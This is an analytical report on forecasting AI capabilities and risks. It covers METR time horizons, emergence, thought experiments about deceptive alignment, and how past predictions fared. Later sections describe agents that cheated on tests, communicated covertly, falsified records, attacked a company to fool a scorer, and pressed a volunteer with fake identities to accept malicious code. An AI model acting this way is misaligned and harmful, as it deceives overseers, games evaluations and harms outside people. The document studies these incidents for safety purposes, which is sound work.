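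METR ignores how long the AI takes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. The model may also be unreliable on some shorter tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of only about 70 minutes.

The human times also come from people who were new to the project. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a skilled newcomer 12 hours might therefore take an experienced team member between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that human time is an inconsistent measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Models fail at some simple spatial puzzles but can quickly finish work that would take people an extremely long time.

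### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, or about 3.8 doublings. The date when a model reaches a one-month horizon therefore depends on how long each doubling takes.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, close to the 131-day figure.

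The table shows how many months after March 2026 a model would reach 167 hours at each rate. The second row uses only tasks that METR has kept private, and the third requires 80% success.

| Starting horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, at 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, at 50% success, private tasks only | 4.5 | 13 months | 18 months | 31 months |
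| About 70 minutes, at 80% success | 7.2 | 21 months | 29 months | 49 months |

In the first row, the dates run from February 2027 to May 2028. Leaving out the public tasks adds two to five months. Requiring 80% success adds 10 to 23 months, assuming the 80% horizon doubles at the same rate, as Kwa and colleagues found it roughly did. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with a month of work would need a success rate well above 80%, which METR has too few tasks to measure.

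### Why the doubling times differ

The doubling times differ partly because they cover different periods. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024, so a line fitted to all the data since 2019 gives a longer doubling time than one fitted only to recent models.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models themselves had not changed.

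Nobody knows which rate will continue, because that depends on what is causing the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new estimates, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. But METR's November study of Anthropic suggests progress there has sped up because the company uses AI to develop AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to this but was very unsure of the figure. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration.

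Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do may not rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

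### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR says that none takes more than 30 hours. An extrapolation to 167 hours therefore reaches more than five times the length of the longest task in the set.

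The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain as well. METR had timed human completions for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it estimated the lengths of the rest. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had made the real curve slope gently, so it reached 50% later than the steeper curve fitted to the altered results.

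METR has since changed what it measures. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

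A month of real research contains many such decisions, so a 167-hour horizon on tasks that a program can score would not show that a model could do a researcher's job for a month. Records from OpenAI's own research also suggest this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models.

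Those success rates are much lower than METR's curves would suggest for tasks of that length, but they have roughly doubled or tripled since March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons in real work are also growing more slowly, citing OpenAI's results at 80% success between June and October. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. OpenAI's data cannot settle the question, because staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

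### Ability and behaviour

A time horizon measures whether a model can complete a task, but the supervision group also needs to know how the model will do it. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

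The estimate depended heavily on how METR found and treated these attempts. The model's horizon changes depending on whether they count as successes or failures, and neither figure measures how often the model cheats. Researchers could track the cheating rate across models, but METR thinks the wording of the test instructions affects it, so the trend would be hard to interpret. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks and stated that it did not assess whether the model was aligned.

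### Emergence as a limit on trends

Extrapolation can also miss emergence, the appearance of something new, such as an ability, as a system grows. In a 2022 series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt argued that future systems would differ in kind from current ones because scale had already changed AI in this way several times. He took the phrase "more is different" from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how large collections of simple parts can behave in ways the parts do not.

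Steinhardt's oldest example is computer storage. In 1981 a gigabyte cost more than $100,000, so learning from large amounts of data was hardly practical. By 1990 it cost about $9,000, and researchers at IBM had begun building translation systems that learned from millions of sentences. A second example is faster hardware, which later made large neural networks practical. The third is GPT-3, which learned to translate from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it specifically for translation.

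The most abrupt case is "grokking", which Power and colleagues reported in 2021 after training small networks on problems in arithmetic and logic. After 1,000 training steps the networks answered all the practice problems correctly but failed almost every new one. After about 100,000 steps their scores on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first 50,000 steps would have expected no improvement on new problems.

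Steinhardt dated his four examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. Four examples are weak evidence for an acceleration, and he admitted that he might have remembered recent ones more easily. Whether a change looks sudden also depends on what people were measuring. For instance, someone who had followed the steady gains in data efficiency that Steinhardt later described might have expected what GPT-3 could do.

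Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo developed this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. The whole answer is right with that chance multiplied by itself ten times:

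| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 improved steadily at individual digits in arithmetic, but scores that counted only fully correct answers stayed near zero and then jumped. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores rose gradually. They also reported that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of language tests appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

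Later work found that this does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when scored on a continuous scale. Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked inside networks that grokked arithmetic and found that the general method had formed gradually before scores on new problems jumped.

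Snell and colleagues tried to use such early signs in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases this let them predict when the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. Such a warning is useful to a company planning its next model, but it would not help much with systems ten years away.

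The objection about scoring also matters less for safety than it first seems. An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a computer fails if any one of them goes wrong, so the victim cares about the all-or-nothing score. Defenders get a warning from gradual progress on the separate steps only if somebody is measuring them.

### Erdil's case for first principles

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, thinks that current abilities are a poor guide to what AI will do in a decade (*What AI can currently do is not the story*, 2025). He grants that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it cannot do at all, he prefers to estimate the difficulty from first principles, for example by considering what the human brain needs to perform them.

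He gives examples of economists who assumed that future AI would be an improved version of the AI they knew. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that computers depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, just as deep learning was making this untrue. Later in the decade others described AI as a machine for making predictions, and then models began to generate text and images. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics, answering questions and producing images.

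Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu estimates that language models could affect about 20% of work and that about 23% of this would be worth automating, which gives 4.6% of all work. He then applies a modest cost saving to that 4.6%. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for better language models but leaves out everything else AI will learn to do over those ten years.

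His own estimate starts from the brain, which he takes to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain has performed about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by age 30. The largest AI training runs had passed that number about two years before he wrote. Since AI still could not match people at everything, he concluded that it lacked a good enough learning algorithm.

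Erdil argues that physical limits kept evolution's search for an algorithm for human-level intelligence below 10<sup>45</sup> operations. He estimated that people had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations so far, which left 15 to 19 tenfold increases to reach that limit. He expected three of these by 2030 and treated each as equally likely to produce the discovery, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He halved the higher figure because the model might be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true chance was significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

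The weakest step is treating each tenfold increase as equally likely. Nobody knows how much searching the discovery needs, and if it needs 10<sup>40</sup> operations, three more tenfold increases would not produce it. Erdil also chose examples where extrapolation had failed without making a similar list of failed estimates from first principles. His argument is still a good reason not to treat a task as difficult just because today's AI fails at it. But like a time horizon, his estimate covers only what AI will be able to do, not how it would use those abilities.

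### Thought experiments as a third anchor

Thought experiments can address behaviour directly. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) used "anchor" to mean a class of things similar enough to future AI to suggest predictions about it. Current systems are the most obvious anchor, but they lack whatever abilities will emerge later. Humans are another, because they can do many things that AI cannot do yet, but using them risks anthropomorphism, the assumption that an AI system would think and feel as people do.

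His third anchor is an ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that always chooses whatever best achieves its objective. Bostrom used one in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. A person would stop out of boredom or conscience, and a current system couldn't carry out the plan. The optimiser has neither limit, so it can reveal a danger that the other two anchors hide.

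Steinhardt used the ideal optimiser as a reference point for thinking about future AI, without claiming that real AI would be one. It ignores nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, including that training changes them gradually and that people can examine their internal workings. He thought that relying mainly on it made researchers too pessimistic.

One reader of *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* objected that comparing AI with people is justified, because humans are almost the only general thinkers anyone has seen. Steinhardt answered that a class with a single member is a weak basis for prediction. He preferred to compare AI with complex systems, a broad class that includes brains, companies, economies and ecosystems, where many interacting parts also produce behaviour that nobody designed.

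He also asked what would happen if an AI agent learned mostly after training, from the information it encountered while working. Its behaviour would then depend less on what its developers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it already had. The change could come quickly, because this type of learning is much faster than training. The developers would soon be supervising a system rather different from the one they had tested, so the thought experiment gives them a reason to repeat their tests during a long job.

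### A model that behaves well only during training

*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through one thought experiment in detail. In it, developers train a model by rewarding the actions they want. The model is an ideal optimiser that has come to want something else, and it cares about the future as much as the present. It also understands that training will change it whenever it acts against the developers' wishes.

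In an invented example, a model scores one point each time it pursues its own aim and none when it does what its developers want. It goes through 100 rounds of training, followed by 10,000 rounds of ordinary use. If it pursues its aim immediately, it scores perhaps five points before training removes that aim. If it does what the developers want for all 100 training rounds, training leaves the aim intact, and the model can score 10,000 points afterwards. Its best strategy is therefore to look aligned until training ends, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

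Steinhardt at first thought this was crazy. The model would have to make long-term plans and understand its own training, and the models he knew were bad at both. But these abilities are useful for many tasks, so he thought training on varied tasks could well produce them. He noted that emergence justified predicting only abilities he had some reason to expect.

There were other reasons to doubt that training would produce a deceptive model. A model that wants what its developers want would also score perfectly in training, so the scores do not favour the deceptive one. A model would probably learn what the developers want before it was clever enough to plan against them. Most agents, including people, do not maximise any fixed objective, and detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong.

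*ML systems will have weird failure modes* concludes that its thought experiment is unlikely to happen exactly as written, but that something similar might. One reader objected that the argument had no connection to real systems and assumed that a network would become self-aware during training. That is a fair objection to using the thought experiment to estimate how likely deception is. It does not affect the more modest conclusion that good behaviour in training is equally consistent with a model that shares its developers' aims and one that is waiting to pursue different aims.

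As a result, Steinhardt became more interested in checking how a model reaches its answers, since the answers alone cannot distinguish the two cases. He also wanted to study drives, such as curiosity, that might lead a model to make long-term plans even without a fixed objective, and to look for larger models that did worse in unfamiliar situations, although the evidence at the time suggested that larger models did better.

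Researchers who propose a thought experiment should state its assumptions clearly enough for others to dispute them one at a time, explain why each might come true, and name something to look for in existing systems. The deception story meets all three requirements. For example, its argument would fail if researchers found that models never learn about their own training.

A thought experiment misleads readers who forget its assumptions. Steinhardt pointed out that early thought experiments about AI imagined a single system far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. Later ones gave AI neat "goals" that may not correspond to anything inside a neural network. He thought such stories were more useful for identifying problems than for providing the accurate details engineers need to solve them.

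Steinhardt compared the situation with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago by piling up uranium. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 an uncontrolled reaction would kill everyone nearby within two hours. Extrapolating from the visible effects of the first 56 layers would have given no warning. Fermi knew where the threshold was from theory and careful measurement, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. AI researchers have no such theory or measurements yet. Steinhardt hoped they could develop both by combining thought experiments with well-chosen tests of existing systems.

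### How much weight to give each anchor

Good forecasters often average several views, so Steinhardt gave each of his anchors a rough weight. The weights add up to 10.7, and dividing each by this total gives its share. The last column contains invented forecasts of the chance that a future model will hide its mistakes from its supervisors.

| Anchor | Weight | Share | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
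| Current AI systems | 4 | 37% | 10% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% | 30% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% | 70% |
| Six others: other animals (0.1), corporations and biological systems (0.2 each), humans (0.3), the economy (0.4) and evolution (0.5) | 1.7 | 16% | 30% |

The weighted average of these forecasts is 30%. Steinhardt thought swapping the weights of current systems and thought experiments would be just as defensible, and that would raise the forecast to 41%. He rejected ratios as extreme as five to one in either direction. With a weight of 5 for current systems and 1 for thought experiments, the forecast would be 24%, and with the reverse it would be 47%. Two people could therefore agree on the forecast from every anchor and still reach combined forecasts that differ by about a factor of two.

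Steinhardt had already answered a reader who thought he was presenting philosophy as better than engineering at predicting sudden changes. The reader pointed out that all of Steinhardt's examples came from engineering, and asked for evidence that philosophers had predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming either was better. He thought machine-learning researchers relied by default on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he recommended something closer to 50/50. His own split was 70/30 in favour of empiricism, because he loves data, but he considered 30/70 reasonable too.

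If the supervision group used only current systems and thought experiments, with the same invented forecasts, the default weighting would give a 13% chance that the model hides its mistakes. Weighting the two equally would give 40%. The reader's request for evidence was reasonable, because the choice of weighting should depend partly on how well each method has predicted earlier systems.

Another reader doubted that general weights make sense, since future AI will probably resemble humans in some ways but not others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought that assigning numbers would expose disagreements people usually leave unstated. The weights should vary with the question. METR's measurements deserve most of the weight in a forecast of how well next year's models will write software, but much less in a forecast of whether a model will behave differently when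 it detects that nobody is checking.

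## How well have these methods predicted what later systems did?

A reader asked Steinhardt whether philosophers had predicted anything better than engineers, and wanted to see a track record. A fair track record needs dated predictions, a statement of what observation would confirm each one, and a count of the misses as well as the hits. A prediction without a date can never fail, and if nobody has stated what would confirm it, its supporters can decide that afterwards.

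Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts from around the start of 2025 with where AI was at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of professional hacking puzzles, forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Extrapolating a year ahead worked fairly well for benchmarks and less well for AI's effects on the world, but most warnings about AI safety are much less precise than these forecasts.

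### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

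Clark and Amodei used this example to warn more generally that reward hacking can sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous behaviour. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the same boat to show how an agent can pursue rewards for progress towards a goal instead of the goal itself. Clark and Amodei gave no date and did not describe the dangerous behaviour, so nobody can score their warning as a forecast, but they did identify a cause that later researchers could look for.

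The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks like the same failure on a far larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account, written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

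In both cases the agents pursued a score at the expense of what their developers wanted. But the investigation did not cover how training produced the 2026 behaviour, so it cannot confirm that the cause was the same.

The agents also knew more than the boat did about what people wanted. The boat had only its points to go on, while the ExploitGym agents were told in writing to use one particular weakness in each target program. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. Clark and Amodei's warning has therefore held up better than the three remedies they suggested, which were having agents learn from human demonstrations, giving them human feedback, and training them on many similar games so that they would pick up common sense about the goal. All three are mainly ways to convey what people want, and would not be enough for an agent that already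 knows this and does something else.

Many of these agents also risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the other agents. This fits the boat race poorly, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice it. One researcher suggested to the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain the behavior, but checking it was outside the scope of their investigation.

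### Agents that act without permission

The test conditions made the agents more likely to misbehave. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

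The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Their figures for the number of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

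The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, carried out with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

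AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs it had also worded the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no permitted solution. But agents sometimes exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of AISI's sealed environment.

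Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

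The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The phrase suggests a servant that grants a wish by means its owner would have forbidden. It describes both incidents better than Steinhardt's thought experiment about deceptive alignment, in which a model hides an aim of its own until training ends. The agents that Wijk and colleagues saw tried to fool an automated scorer, not people, and did not try to disguise their written reasoning. Mythos 5 did try to deceive people, but apparently to finish its assigned task. Thought experiments had drawn attention to deception before it appeared in practice, though the best-known one described a different kind of deception.

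### A biology trial and a feedback loop

Other results have fallen short of the warnings. Many researchers fear that AI could help beginners make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

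Four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). Experts had predicted that 27% of the group with language models, or about 21 people, would succeed. Superforecasters had predicted 12%.

The trial shows clearly that the forecasters overestimated the beginners, but it is much less clear that they overestimated the help from AI. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The ratio the forecasters expected, 27 to 12 or 2.25, is within that range. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any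 single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

In Epoch AI's survey, by contrast, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Forecasters seem too relaxed when judged by a company's rating of its own models but too worried when judged by what beginners managed to do in a laboratory, so a prediction has to specify in advance which observation will test it.

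I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined a weaker possibility, which they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

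Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or roughly 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would therefore have to raise AI research productivity by more than about 15%.

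Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even four is very likely an overestimate.

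They acknowledge that the calculation is rough. If the first number were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 10%, barely above their estimate. They also think that each extra point now adds more than it used to, so an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's November study does not show that Anthropic's progress would keep accelerating without more computing power. Good's prediction remains untested because nobody has built the machine he described. In May 2026 Clark made a related forecast that people will be able to score, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor.

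### Disinformation in the 2024 elections

People who warned about near-term harms have also made predictions, the best-known recent ones about elections. In 2023, commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" of AI-generated falsehoods, a phrase quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. In August 2024, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" that year's American election, but that nobody knew how much. His prediction could hardly fail, because a single misled voter would have been enough to prove it right.

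The stronger warnings about AI's effect on elections were poor predictions. *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI in the national elections of 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted no misinformation apocalypse, studied 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

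*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If fakes had little effect because easily made lies were already plentiful, better AI may not change much in later elections, but if creators feared the consequences, weak enforcement could make them bolder.

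Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions did not come true but argues that there is too little data to conclude that AI had no effect. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* was describing a flood of fakes and reported that most state laws on them only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. The outcome in 2024 therefore doesn't settle what will happen in later elections. But anyone who moves the warning to the next election without saying what evidence would count against it is doing what sceptics accuse superintelligence forecasters of doing.

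### Forecasts that expected too little

Sceptics about AI's abilities have also made mistakes. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, reaching the 2030 forecast years early.

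A reader of that report noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, which makes the advance look smaller. On its own, a difference of two or three problems is weak evidence that experts underestimate AI.

A larger record supports the same conclusion, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, and it has since scored 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the scores AI later reached on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three results were independent, the chance of all three would be about 1 in 740 by the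 superforecasters' figures and 1 in 43 by the experts'. The same advances raised all three scores, so the error was less extreme than those odds suggest. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had expected too much from climate technology, so the error did not come from a general tendency to expect little of technology.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | What it shows |
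|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect rewards will sometimes lead to dangerous behaviour (OpenAI) | December 2016, no deadline | In July 2026, agents attacked a company, apparently to learn how to fool a scorer | A similar failure appeared in far more capable systems, but nobody can score the timing |
| AI will cause havoc in elections (various commentators) | 2023–24 | Other factors mattered more, though data are scarce | The strongest warnings were wrong for 2024 |
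| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey) | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% | Forecasts of benchmarks a year ahead can be accurate |
| 27% of beginners will complete laboratory tasks with AI, and 12% without (Hong and colleagues' forecasters) | Before the results | 5.2% and 6.6% | The tasks were harder than expected, and the effect of AI is still uncertain |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute's panel) | November–December 2025 | At least 33% | The median expert expected too little, on a small set of problems |

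### Choosing which predictions to count

These five cases cannot give a success rate for either side, because nobody chose them in 2016, before the outcomes were known. People still write about the boat race partly because later failures resemble it. Researchers published many other warnings in those years, and the ones that did not come true are easy to forget. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and Epoch AI's survey avoid this problem because the organisers fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers.

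Counting only some of a person's predictions can also make them seem more or less reliable than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the 2024 elections but, as they admitted, wrong about AI's progress at hacking.

Incident rates need the same care. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the forbidden message board during the attack joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. The 90% figure therefore covers only agents that had already broken one rule, usually after receiving an impossible task. AISI also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers can at least see how common the behaviour was in its tests. It is auditing past evaluations for incidents it may have missed.

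### From a misbehaving agent to lost control

The larger claim is that people could permanently lose control of an advanced AI system. For this to happen, an agent would have to take actions its operators had forbidden, hide them, keep going when people tried to stop it, and become too powerful for anyone to regain control later. The 2026 incidents clearly support the first of these conditions. They also show some ability to conceal. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but all the examples they found were small, obvious tests.

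There is less evidence for the other steps. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the security alert, but the agents had begun their unauthorised activity three days earlier. OpenAI has said its agents were already using forbidden message boards in May, two months before the attack. People were therefore slower to notice the behaviour than AISI was to stop it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do much more harm.

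If someone gave each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If the incidents then made that person certain of the first step, the total would double to 12.5%, and all the remaining doubt would be about the other three. Someone who already expected agents to break rules would hardly change their estimate.

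One of the investigators changed her mind. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it might be the last one. A reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That explanation is less sinister but only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence does not require sinister goals.

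The larger claim would gain more support if agents hid harmful actions from people on a large scale, or tried to stop their operators from shutting them down. It would lose support if several generations of more capable agents, given wide access and impossible tasks, stayed within their limits when they had no reason to think anyone was watching.

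## Can present harms build up into a catastrophe?

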